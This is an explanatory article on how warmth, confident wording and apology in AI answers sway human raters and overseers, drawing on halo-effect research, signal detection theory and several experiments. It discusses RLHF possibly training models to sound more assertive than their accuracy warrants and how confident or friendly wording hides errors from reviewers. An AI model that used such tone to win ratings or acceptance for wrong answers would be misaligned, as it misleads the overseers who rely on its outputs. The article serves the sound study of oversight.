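# How warm, confident or apologetic AI answers affect the people who rate and check them

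## What raters and overseers judge, and how tone can change a verdict

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text in reply to requests written in ordinary language. Companies that build or use these models rely on people to judge whether the text is good enough. A rater scores or compares AI answers. Raters can be experts trained in the subject of the answer or lay people without that training. An overseer decides whether an AI output or system goes ahead, needs correction or must stop.

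Raters and overseers mostly want to know whether an answer's content is right, but its tone may also affect their verdict. Research has looked mainly at warmth, assertiveness and apparent sincerity. Warmth is wording that signals friendliness, care or empathy towards the reader. Assertiveness is how confidently a text states its claims, whether or not they are true. Apparent sincerity is wording that suggests candour or regret, such as an apology or an admission of doubt, whether or not it is sincere. The question is whether such wording leads people to give an answer better marks, or more trust, than its correctness warrants.

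### Where people judge AI outputs

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees several answers to one request and scores them or picks the best, and developers then train the model to produce more of what raters liked. PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, illustrates the rating task. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) explains that a participant typed a message, up to four models replied, and the participant scored each reply out of 100. The paper's analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 replies. More than half of the conversations concerned the participant's own values or a controversial topic, where raters have no answer key.

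Red-teamers deliberately try to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults before others do. They have to provoke a reply and then judge, for example, whether a refusal held or whether the model's explanation of its odd behaviour is believable. If they wrongly pass a bad reply, the fault behind it stays in the system, and somebody else may find it later.

Some overseers review an AI system's work before anyone uses it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe "real-time" oversight, in which a person can halt, change or override a single output before it does harm. Their example is a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on a particular patient. Reviewers may also ask the system for explanations or take over the task by hand, according to *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025). Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for human oversight of high-risk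 systems, and the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), considers oversight effective only if it tangibly improves outcomes. That standard is hard to meet for a reviewer with a backlog, and Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance over critical reading.

### One wrong answer in four tones

If an investment falls by 20% and then rises by 20%, is its owner back where she started? She is not, because 100 falls to 80 and then rises to 96. Here is the wrong answer to this invented question in four tones.

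| Tone | Wording |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Yes. The 20% rise cancels the 20% fall, so the investment is back at its starting value. |
| Warm | What a sensible thing to check, and I know how stressful a falling balance can be! Yes, the 20% rise cancels the 20% fall, so the investment is back at its starting value. |
| Assertive | Yes, there is no doubt about it. The 20% rise cancels the 20% fall, so the investment is back at its starting value. |
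| Apologetic | I'm sorry that my last explanation left this unclear. Yes, the 20% rise cancels the 20% fall, so the investment is back at its starting value. |

On correctness alone all four deserve the same mark. (The assertive version is a slight cheat. "There is no doubt" is itself a claim, about how sure the reader may be, and it is false as well. Expressions of certainty and doubt can carry real information in a way that a kind opening does not, so a reader who gives them some weight is not simply being foolish.)

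Suppose a rater gives the warm version a higher mark than the neutral one. She may value the courtesy itself, even if she knows the arithmetic is wrong or has no opinion on it. People disagree about whether courtesy should count, but she has not misjudged the content. Or the tone may have made the content seem truer to her. In that case, she is more convinced that the investment has recovered, and would say so even if asked only about accuracy.

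Kind wording can please people without changing whether they think an answer is correct, or it can convince them that a wrong answer is right. This difference matters a lot for an overseer, who does no damage by enjoying the wording if they still reject the answer. Training data doesn't show the difference, because a wrong answer gets a higher rating in both cases.

To explain why tone could make an answer seem truer, Chen and colleagues draw on the "lens model" of judgement from psychology, in which a judge cannot observe a quality such as accuracy directly and has to infer it from surface cues. They also cite research on fluency, which found that easy-to-read text makes a better impression regardless of its substance. Their own data loosely fit this explanation. Participants perceived longer replies as more factual and informative, while a crude measure of informational density (numbers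 and capitalised words per hundred words) had almost no relation to perceived factuality. However, the associations are small, and the longer replies may well have contained more facts.

### Warmth, competence and the halo effect

Much of the theory here comes from research on how people judge one another. *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, by Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, reviews evidence that these judgements depend mainly on warmth and competence. Warmth concerns a person's intentions and covers friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity and trustworthiness. Competence concerns the ability to act on those intentions and covers intelligence, skill and efficacy. In one line of studies cited in the review, warmth and competence together accounted for 82% of the variance in perceptions of everyday social behaviour. People judge warmth first and give it more weight. In a study of 200 trait words,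 warmth had a weight of 0.58 in the overall evaluation, compared with 0.42 for competence.

"Warmth" here covers more than friendly wording. It would also include an apology, since regret bears on intentions, whereas assertive wording bears more on competence. If people judged warmth and competence independently, a kind opening would not affect how they judged a chatbot's arithmetic.

Fiske and colleagues report that when people judge individuals, warmth and competence correlate positively, though modestly. This is the halo effect, in which a general impression spreads to judgements of separate qualities. For social groups, the correlation is often negative. In every country studied, people saw the old as nice but not smart, and the rich as smart but not nice. So their theory does not settle whether warmth makes a chatbot seem more or less competent. A rater might credit a warm chatbot with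 more competence if they respond to it as an individual, or with less if they place it in a group they see as friendly but not smart.

In *The Halo Effect*, the classic demonstration of that effect, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) staged two interviews of about seven minutes with the same man, a Belgian college instructor with a fairly strong accent, who answered the same questions in both. In the warm version, he said he encouraged class discussion and found it stimulating. In the cold version, he said he allowed little discussion and set weekly quizzes because he could not trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 University of Michigan students saw one version. Their average liking for him on an eight-point scale was 5.48 after the warm interview and 3.18 after the cold one.

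The students also rated his physical appearance, mannerisms and accent. Large majorities of those who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while large majorities of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The warm group split about evenly on his accent, and nearly everyone in the cold group found it irritating.

The instructor may have smiled more when he was playing the warm part. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the versions. These students couldn't hear his accent, so Nisbett and Wilson had to assume it was the same in both.

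The experiment is limited as evidence about AI answers in two ways. The students rated how appealing they found the instructor, which has no correct answer. The instructor also described different ways of teaching, so his manner was not the only thing that changed. *When You're Hot, You're Hot!* comes closer to testing judgments of competence. In that experiment, people who believed a lecturer was warm judged him a more effective teacher than did people who had heard he was cold.

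A 1974 study by Landy and Sigall, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, is a closer parallel. Male students marked an essay supposedly written by either an attractive or an unattractive woman. They gave it substantially higher marks when they believed the attractive woman had written it, and the gap was widest when the essay was poor. The students had the whole text in front of them, but the halo effect came from a photograph rather than the prose.

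Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak halo effect from a strong one. In the weak version, people know little about a quality and guess it from their general impression. In the strong version, the impression changes their judgement of a quality even when they have all the information they need to judge it. The distinction applies well to raters. A lay rater who can't check a claim about drug interactions is in the position the weak version describes, and relying on the impression may be the best he can do. A rater who could easily work out 80 plus 20%, but still passes the warm answer more readily than the neutral one, would be showing the strong effect.

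Neither of them would necessarily notice. Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of their students whether liking the teacher had influenced their ratings of his attributes, and most said it had not. They asked another 56 whether his attributes had influenced how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold interview believed that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, when roughly the reverse had happened. In a companion paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements.

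The PRISM data weakly support this. Participants' reasons for choosing a reply were far more closely associated with the qualities they perceived in it (a standardised association of 0.55) than with measured features such as length (0.045). A rater's assurance that tone made no difference is therefore weak evidence. The same doubt applies to a remedy in the AI Act. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) explains that Article 14 is meant to keep overseers aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Overseers who know about this tendency may still not notice it in a particular case.

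### Keeping correctness apart from tone

If raters cannot report the influence of tone, researchers have to infer it from differences in ratings. Simply comparing warm answers with plain ones is not enough, because friendlier models may also be more accurate, in which case raters are right to favour them. Warm answers may also be longer. Among PRISM replies to the same prompt, each additional standard deviation of length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher out of 100. Chen and colleagues had no independent check on whether the longer replies were more accurate, so they could not distinguish a bias towards length from a sound preference for detail.

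One solution is to hold the content fixed, as in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on warm and neutral chatbots. The researchers first sampled a correct and an incorrect answer to each question from a neutral chatbot. For the incorrect answer, they chose the most common misleading one from search results and used it for everyone who received a wrong answer to that question. They then had a warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers, because it might have given different facts if asked the questions directly. Every warm answer opened with "Amazing question!" and continued with emotional words and emojis. The researchers also removed a few words and links so that right and wrong answers had a similar structure.

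Even so, such a rewrite rarely changes only the tone. Adding a greeting also makes the answer longer, and raters may reward the length itself.

The other solution is to leave the answers unedited and measure correctness separately. Experts score every answer, or the researcher checks it against an answer key, and the researcher then compares the ratings of warm and plain answers that are equally correct. This suits records of real use, where nobody has rewritten the answers. However, it adjusts only for what was measured. For example, raters may notice that an answer left out an important caveat, which a right-or-wrong score would not show.

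Whichever method a study uses, it needs to include right answers as well as wrong ones. If people accept more wrong answers when the tone is warm, they may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or just more willing to accept any answer, and a study with only wrong answers can't distinguish the two.

### False acceptance, discrimination and the threshold

Signal detection theory is the tool for telling these apart. Psychologists first applied it to perception, in tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to catch inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. In the standard account, given in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), each item gives the judge an impression of some strength, and the judge says yes when the impression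 exceeds a threshold. For a reviewer of AI answers, the impression is how right the answer seems. Right answers seem right more often than wrong ones do, but the two ranges of impressions overlap, and every threshold lets some errors through.

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that a rater accepts as right. By itself it does not show how good the rater is, because anyone can reduce it to zero by rejecting every answer. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by d-prime (d′), the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that the rater cannot tell them apart. A threshold shift is a change in how readily the rater accepts any answer, right or wrong, with no change in discrimination.

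*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a paper on visual attention, gives the formula in its simplest form:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of right answers that the rater accepts, F is the false acceptance rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1).

Suppose a reviewer accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones when the tone is neutral. When the tone is warm, she accepts 88% of right answers and 42% of wrong ones.

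- Neutral: d′ = 0.842 − (−0.524) = 1.366
- Warm: d′ = 1.175 − (−0.202) = 1.377

Her discrimination (d′) has stayed near 1.37, but her threshold has moved about a third of a standard deviation towards acceptance. If warmth instead led another reviewer to accept 42% of wrong answers while she still accepted 80% of right ones, her d′ would fall to 1.04. She would have become a worse judge, although her false acceptance rate would be the same as the first reviewer's.

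A changed threshold and failing discrimination also need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items later in a shift, usually because their threshold has changed, so remedies for failing discrimination would not work. An overseer whose threshold has slipped may need a stricter rule for accepting answers, whereas one who can no longer tell right from wrong answers needs better evidence or more time.

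d′ is independent of the threshold only if both sets of impressions follow normal curves with equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that equal spread is often doubtful and that researchers cannot test the full assumption with yes-or-no verdicts. Graded ratings make such a test possible. Researchers who collect only acceptances and rejections should therefore be cautious about claiming that discrimination "did not change".

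How much does the reviewer's new leniency cost? It depends on how many of the answers are wrong.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Correct verdicts, neutral tone | Correct verdicts, warm tone | Errors among accepted answers, neutral tone | Errors among accepted answers, warm tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 85% | 4% | 5% |
| 50% | 75% | 73% | 27% | 32% |
| 90% | 71% | 61% | 77% | 81% |

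The shift lowers her accuracy by two points when half the answers are wrong, and by ten when 90% are wrong. When only 10% are wrong, it raises her accuracy by six points, because she had been rejecting too many good answers and warmth led her to reject fewer. At 40% wrong, her accuracy doesn't change. Researchers who report only the share of correct verdicts can therefore find harm, benefit or no effect from the same change in behaviour, depending on the mix of answers they chose.

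Even when a warm tone reduces a reviewer's total mistakes, the result can be worse, because some mistakes do more harm than others. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) treats the frequency of each kind of case separately from the payoff of each outcome. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the reviewer needlessly rejects 180 right answers when the tone is neutral and 108 when it is warm, but the errors she lets through rise from 30 to 42. Letting through 12 more errors to avoid 72 needless rejections is better only if one missed error does less harm than six needless rejections. That may well be true for a draft email, but it will not be for an insulin dose.

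Tone can also affect raters who compare answers for training, even though they have no fixed threshold for it to shift. If warmth makes any answer, right or wrong, seem better by that same third of a standard deviation, the reviewer in the example would pick the right answer over a wrong one about 83% of the time when both are neutral or both are warm. The figure drops to 77% if only the wrong answer is warm and rises to 89% if only the right one is. A difference in tone between the candidates harms the comparison, and it does most harm where the warmer answer tends to be the wrong one.

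## Experiments on confident wording and judged accuracy

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo examined how much factual errors lower the marks people give to AI answers, and whether an assertive tone stops people from noticing those errors. The tasks were summarising a news article, writing a product description from a specification, and explaining how to do something.

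### How little a factual error costs

In the first experiment, one group of crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) scored each of 900 answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked which of ten possible errors each answer contained, such as repetition, refusal of a reasonable request and factual mistakes. Hosking and colleagues used a regression to estimate how many points each error took off the overall score. Refusals lowered the score the most. Factual errors and misstatements of material in the user's own request lowered it much less.

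Raters may have missed factual errors rather than cared little about them. The people giving overall scores were not told to check anything, and a mistake they overlooked could not lower the score they gave. The people marking errors were told to use Wikipedia or Google, but even they agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). Unreliable marking makes a regression underestimate how much errors lower scores.

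The experiment also showed a halo effect, in which raters apparently judged answers less accurate when they were irrelevant to the request. As an attention check, the researchers included some answers that a model had written to a different request. These answers deserved low marks for relevance, but they were as accurate as usual, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked more factual errors in them.

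The people who marked errors also gave an overall score after finishing the list. Their scores tracked the errors more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the list, so the order in which raters do these tasks affects what their scores measure.

### Assertive and cautious versions of the same task

In the second experiment, the researchers either added one of four hidden instructions to a request or left it unchanged. The assertive instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well. The cautious one asked for a defensive and uncertain reply, as if the topic were unfamiliar. The other two asked for simple or complex language. Five models produced 1,500 answers in all, and crowdworkers supplied 7,200 annotations, including quality checks. One group of workers gave the overall scores, another marked the errors,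 and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was.

An instruction to sound authoritative might change how many mistakes a model makes, so the authors checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and used their verdicts to estimate the true error rate. The table shows the results for factual errors, excluding refusals. The last column is calculated from the other two and assumes that every error the crowdworkers marked was real.

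| Tone | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the authors | Most that crowdworkers can have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

As the tone became more assertive, the authors found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. On these figures, the crowdworkers' false acceptance rate was at least 43% for cautious answers and at least 91% for assertive ones. The pattern was similar for misstatements of the user's material.

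Complex language did not have the same effect. Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones (4.4% and 5.1%), while the authors found fewer in the complex ones (18.6% versus 25.0%). If anything, the crowdworkers missed more errors in the simple answers. This is evidence against the idea that any impressive style will hide mistakes.

Answers rated as more assertive also got higher ratings for overall quality. The correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. But raters were asked "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and a good answer is usually more persuasive than a bad one, so some of the correlation may have nothing to do with tone. Hosking and colleagues say the direction of causation is hard to determine.

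### What else the instructions changed

The hidden instructions changed much more than tone, so a rater comparing the answers could be comparing different facts. When asked how to make sloe gin with no added instruction, Cohere's model Command 52B gave a recipe with 500 grams of fruit per litre of gin. Its assertive answer called for half a cup of berries, boiled in water with sugar. Its cautious answer disclaimed knowledge of sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead.

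The cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main results and report that including them makes little difference to the conclusions. Leaving them out has a drawback, because the remaining cautious answers are those where the model attempted the task, perhaps on easier requests. Refusal is also hard to separate from tone. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants perceived refusals as less confident than made-up answers, and made-up answers as less confident than genuine ones.

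The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. This may explain why the authors found fewer errors in them, but not why crowdworkers reported more.

A bigger weakness is how the study estimated the true error rate. The "experts" were the authors, who knew what they expected to find and could easily tell which answers sounded assertive. They concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. They also rated few answers. Three hundred examples across five tones leaves at most 60 for each, and the published percentages correspond to about 14 faulty answers out of 57 in the assertive tone and 6 out of 48 in the cautious one. With samples that small, the true error rate could plausibly be 15% to 37% for assertive answers and 6% to 25% for cautious ones. The claim that assertive answers contained more errors is therefore shaky. It is safer to conclude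 that crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive answers, since the 2.2% they flagged is far below even 15%.

The results also don't show whether assertiveness changed how readily raters marked answers as faulty or made them worse at telling faulty answers from correct ones. Separating the two would require the share of correct answers that crowdworkers wrongly marked as faulty, but the published rates combine those false alarms with correctly identified faults.

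The models (Command, Falcon, MPT and Llama 2) all date from 2023 or earlier. Newer models make different mistakes, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for them. Later experiments with tighter controls have tested the separate question of whether people still trust assertive wording.

### Does training on ratings make models more assertive?

If raters reward assertiveness, RLHF should produce more of it. Hosking and colleagues offer what they call preliminary evidence that it does. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B, which learned from preference scores by a different method. But the models also differed in developer, size and training data, any of which could explain the gap. The paper acknowledges that a proper test would train the same base model with and without RLHF. The comparison does show that models can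 earn similar quality ratings while differing in assertiveness.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, suggest two possible reasons why models explain doubtful answers so convincingly, but test neither. One is RLHF. The other is that a language model writes by continuing the text so far, so once it has given an answer, the most likely continuation may be an explanation that supports it, whatever raters prefer.

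More recent models still seem to hedge less than people do. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), human advisers used hedging terms roughly 40% more often than the models did. The pressure towards confidence may also come from AI raters. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven language models scored hedged and confident versions of job-interview answers, and all seven scored the confident versions higher, by 0.41 to 1.30 points.

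### More or less confidence in the same answer

Steyvers and colleagues came closer than Hosking and colleagues to changing the wording alone. They fixed a model's answer to each question, then had the model explain it at three levels of confidence: "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". The first is also an admission of doubt, like the wording Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. The explanations also came in three lengths, which made nine versions. Each of 179 participants saw 40 questions, with one version per question, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Most participants knew little about the subjects.

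Each step up in expressed confidence raised the participants' estimates of accuracy. For all three models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini), the data were more than 100 times as likely if the wording had an effect as if it had none.

Even here, the content sometimes changed along with the wording. When the researchers asked for an unsure explanation, the model often supplied reasons for doubt. In one case it began by saying it was not sure of answer A, which was correct, and ended by saying the correct answer was D. A participant who trusted A less after reading that was following the argument. To check that their results held when the wording was produced differently, the researchers ran a further experiment with 81 people, in which they asked the model to rewrite its original explanation with more or less confidence. The pattern was the same.

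Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *When Should I Trust This?*. In June 2025 they showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right for some participants and wrong for others. The wrong plant answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, and the wrong medical one gave a starting dose five times too high. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

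| | Average perceived accuracy (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| High confidence shown | 3.77 |
| Low confidence shown | 3.62 |
| Answer correct | 3.77 |
| Answer incorrect | 3.62 |

An arbitrary sign of confidence therefore affected judged accuracy about as much as whether the answer was true. Both effects were small, around a sixth of a standard deviation. The experiment found no interaction between them, meaning no sign that confidence helped wrong answers more or less than right ones. In signal detection terms, this looks like a shift in threshold with little change in discrimination, although participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones to begin with.

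Only one of the four confidence signs changed the answer's wording; the others were two kinds of label and a percentage. For the plant question, the confident wording was that "plant experts agree" on the advice, and the unconfident wording was that few sources gave the same instructions. These are claims about evidence, so a reader has some reason to act on them. The size of the effect did not differ detectably between the four signs, but the result is better evidence about displayed confidence in general than about tone.

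Participants then learned whether the answer was right. After that, the type of sign they had seen no longer reliably affected their trust in the chatbot, while correctness had a very large effect. Overseers who get prompt feedback about mistakes may be able to correct an early impression, but raters who score answers for training often never learn whether an answer was right.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) isolated the effect of wording by hiding the answer. They gave bilingual participants hard geography questions with only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. Each of the three language pairs, English with French, German or Japanese, had 45 participants. When the opening expressed strong certainty, participants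 chose to rely on the reply 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Since participants had no answer to judge, the differences in reliance between openings must have come from the wording, though the choice was more artificial than a real rating task.

Participants relied even more on plain openings, such as "The answer is...", than on strongly certain ones. People already take an unqualified statement as confident, so it doesn't need words of certainty to be believed. This may help explain why the crowdworkers in the 2023 experiment missed so many errors in answers written without special instructions. It also suggests that removing words such as "definitely" would do little to make raters more careful.

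### Longer explanations

Longer explanations also made participants think answers were more likely to be correct. Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short ones (24 to 34 words) and replies that gave only the answer and a statement of confidence (about nine words).

The extra reasoning in long explanations shifted participants' threshold for judging an answer correct, but did not make them better at telling which answers were correct. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word replies. Guessing gives 0.5. The data favoured no difference between the two by about four to one.

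The participants lacked expertise, so the reasoning in a long explanation may have done little more than make the answer look better to them. Someone who knows mechanics can find the flaw in a long explanation of a collision between two carts, but has no reasoning to check in a nine-word reply. Hosking and colleagues also found that raters preferred longer answers, until the answers became repetitive.

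### When confident wording carries information

Trusting a confident answer is sensible if confident answers are more often right, which depends on the model. Rathi and colleagues prompted models to express certainty or doubt while answering multiple-choice exam questions in English. GPT-4o got about 19% of the questions wrong overall but 11% of those it answered with strong certainty. For the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 41% and 38%, so its confident wording was almost no guide to accuracy. Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk of misplaced trust by multiplying such error rates by the rate at which people rely on strongly worded answers. The resulting risk is 7% for GPT-4o in English and 25% for Llama 3.1 8B. The estimate is rough because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia.

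Steyvers and colleagues tested what would happen if a model's wording reflected how likely it was to be right. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60. When the researchers kept only the ratings where the confidence expressed in the explanation happened to match the model's probability, people's AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69.

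Those figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to give good results on the same data. With GPT-3.5, the best cut-offs gave 0.69, while the average over all the cut-offs they tried was 0.65, which is still better than the result for ordinary explanations.

Matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful but did not know which one to choose instead. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a similar finding about numerical confidence scores, which brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy without improving their decisions. Matched wording could still help a rater who only has to score an answer, or an overseer who can send a doubtful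 case to someone else.

Showing a model's uncertainty can also unintentionally lower people's confidence in their own answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants answered questions with a model's help, and some saw one of three displays of how uncertain its output was. None of the displays changed their confidence in the model's response, but two lowered their confidence in their own final answers, from 4.25 out of 5 to 4.09 and 3.96.

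## Experiments with warm and empathetic chatbots

Unlike confident wording, a compliment such as "Amazing question!" isn't a claim about the answer. Readers who trust an answer more because of a compliment are making a mistake, unless friendlier chatbots happen to be more accurate. The evidence that people make this mistake is less clear than the evidence that they respond to confident wording. Studies of warmth have tested different things, including praise, emojis, chatty delivery and sympathy, and their results conflict.

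### Warm and neutral answers to the same questions

*The Decision to Verify*, by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, comes closest to testing whether warmth makes people more likely to accept a chatbot's wrong answers. In the final sample, 199 people each answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each participant was randomly assigned a warm or a neutral chatbot for all six questions. The chatbot's suggested answer appeared with every question, and three of the six suggestions were wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot further questions, open a Google search with one click or consult any other source, and they earned a small bonus for accuracy.

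The wrong suggestions were easy to believe. For example, one question asked which non-primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, based on a 2001 study. The wrong suggestion was Asian elephants, whose study came five years later and became more famous.

The researchers counted a participant as agreeing if her final answer matched the chatbot's suggestion. The table shows the estimated effect of the warm style, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if warmth had no effect.

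| Outcome | Effect of warmth (log-odds) | Odds multiplied by | 95% interval for the multiplier | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the chatbot was wrong | 0.72 | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.9 | .030 |
| Agreement when the chatbot was right | 0.66 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.8 | .057 |
| Agreement on all questions | 0.47 | 1.6 | 0.9 to 2.7 | .077 |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.7 | 0.4 to 1.3 | .347 |
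| Accuracy on all questions | 0.18 | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.6 | .225 |

Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong suggestion. On that estimate, someone who would have accepted half of the neutral chatbot's wrong suggestions would accept about two-thirds of the warm one's. The estimated effect on agreeing with right suggestions was almost as large, so someone who would have accepted 80% of the neutral chatbot's right suggestions would accept about 89% of the warm one's.

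This looks like a threshold shift, which would also explain why accuracy hardly changed. Half the suggestions were right, so agreeing more often gained participants some marks and lost them others. They also lost fewer marks than the agreement figures imply, because each question had four options and some people who rejected the chatbot's wrong suggestion would have picked a different wrong answer anyway.

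The researchers emphasized the result for wrong suggestions because only that one passed the usual cut-off of .05. However, 0.72 and 0.66 differ by far less than the uncertainty in either figure, and the researchers did not test whether the effect of warmth depended on correctness. A rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent puts the multiplier for right suggestions anywhere from 0.4 to 2.4 times the multiplier for wrong ones. Warmth could have made people considerably worse or better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, and this experiment would probably not have detected it.

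It is uncertain whether warmth raised agreement at all. The p-value of .030 would miss the .025 cut-off that researchers commonly use when they run a test twice, here once for right suggestions and once for wrong ones. The statistical models also adjusted for how hard participants thought each question was for the chatbot and how much they trusted chatbots in general, but participants gave both ratings after seeing the chatbot's manner. If warmth influenced those ratings, adjusting for them could hide or distort part of its effect.

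The researchers excluded anyone who had agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. They wanted to remove careless participants, but the rule could also exclude people who relied completely on the chatbot.

Participants rated the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.66, so the experiment compared a fairly warm chatbot with a very warm one.

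### Whether checking helps

In the same experiment, warmth had no detectable effect on whether participants checked ordinary websites. 82 participants visited them for all six questions and 63 visited none. If warmth did raise agreement, it probably did so when people weighed up what they had found, rather than by stopping them from looking. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that participants faced conflicting sources and that the friendly manner made them more likely to favour the chatbot.

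Only seven of the 199 people mentioned the chatbot's manner when they explained how they had decided whether to trust it. Four gave it as a reason to distrust the chatbot and three as a reason to trust it. That the other 192 didn't mention it is weak evidence that it didn't affect them, because Nisbett and Wilson's students were mostly unaware of a much larger influence.

People who visited more websites were no more accurate. The researchers think participants started with the chatbot's suggestion in mind and settled for a single page that supported it. Such pages were easy to find because the wrong suggestions came from misleading search results.

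Participants who consulted other AI tools scored higher, and the researchers propose consulting them as a way to check answers. But when a participant visited more AI sources than usual for a particular question, they were no more likely to get that question right. The participants who consulted other tools may simply have been better at finding answers.

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify* (2026), tested a more direct aid. Their 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one request from a list and got false information back in a highly or less conversational style. Some of the claims were absurd, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, 2026). Participants still found the information more credible in the highly conversational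 style.

A conversational style involves more than warmth, so the result is only indirect evidence about warmth. In an earlier conference abstract on an experiment of the same size and design, Liao and Sundar credited a sense of social presence, roughly the feeling of dealing with somebody. In the later journal article, they report that conversational delivery weakened people's usual idea of machines as mechanical, incapable of subjective judgement and blind to emotion. These explanations may overlap, but the mechanism looks less settled than the main finding.

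The assistant also came with one of four aids to checking:

- no aid at all
- an icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that participants could click to check whether evidence supported the answer
- the same kind of button, which participants had to click before they could continue

The icon alone did not make people more sceptical. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those given the choice clicked. People who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, which could explain the lower trust among them but not among people who had to click.

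The assistant never gave a true answer, so the experiment cannot show whether checking made people better at spotting false claims or just more doubtful of everything. But the result suggests that a standing warning about AI mistakes will do little unless the overseer also has to look at some evidence.

### Warmth compared with competence

People might care much less about a chatbot's conversational delivery or emoji than about signs that it knows its subject. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. They instructed a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth, and the same three levels of competence, by which they meant capability and coherence. Fifty-eight people talked to all nine combinations about a topic such as biology or relationship advice, and rated each on seven-point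 scales.

A second group of 57 people used chatbots that varied in two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy means working out what another person thinks or feels. Affective empathy means sharing the feeling or, for a chatbot, writing as if it does. The table shows how much ratings rose from the lowest to the highest level of empathy.

| Quality varied | Trust | Usefulness | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
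| Competence | +2.31 | +3.02 | no significant effect |
| Warmth | +0.60 | +0.53 | +1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.87 | +0.37 |
| Affective empathy | no significant effect | no significant effect | +0.49 |

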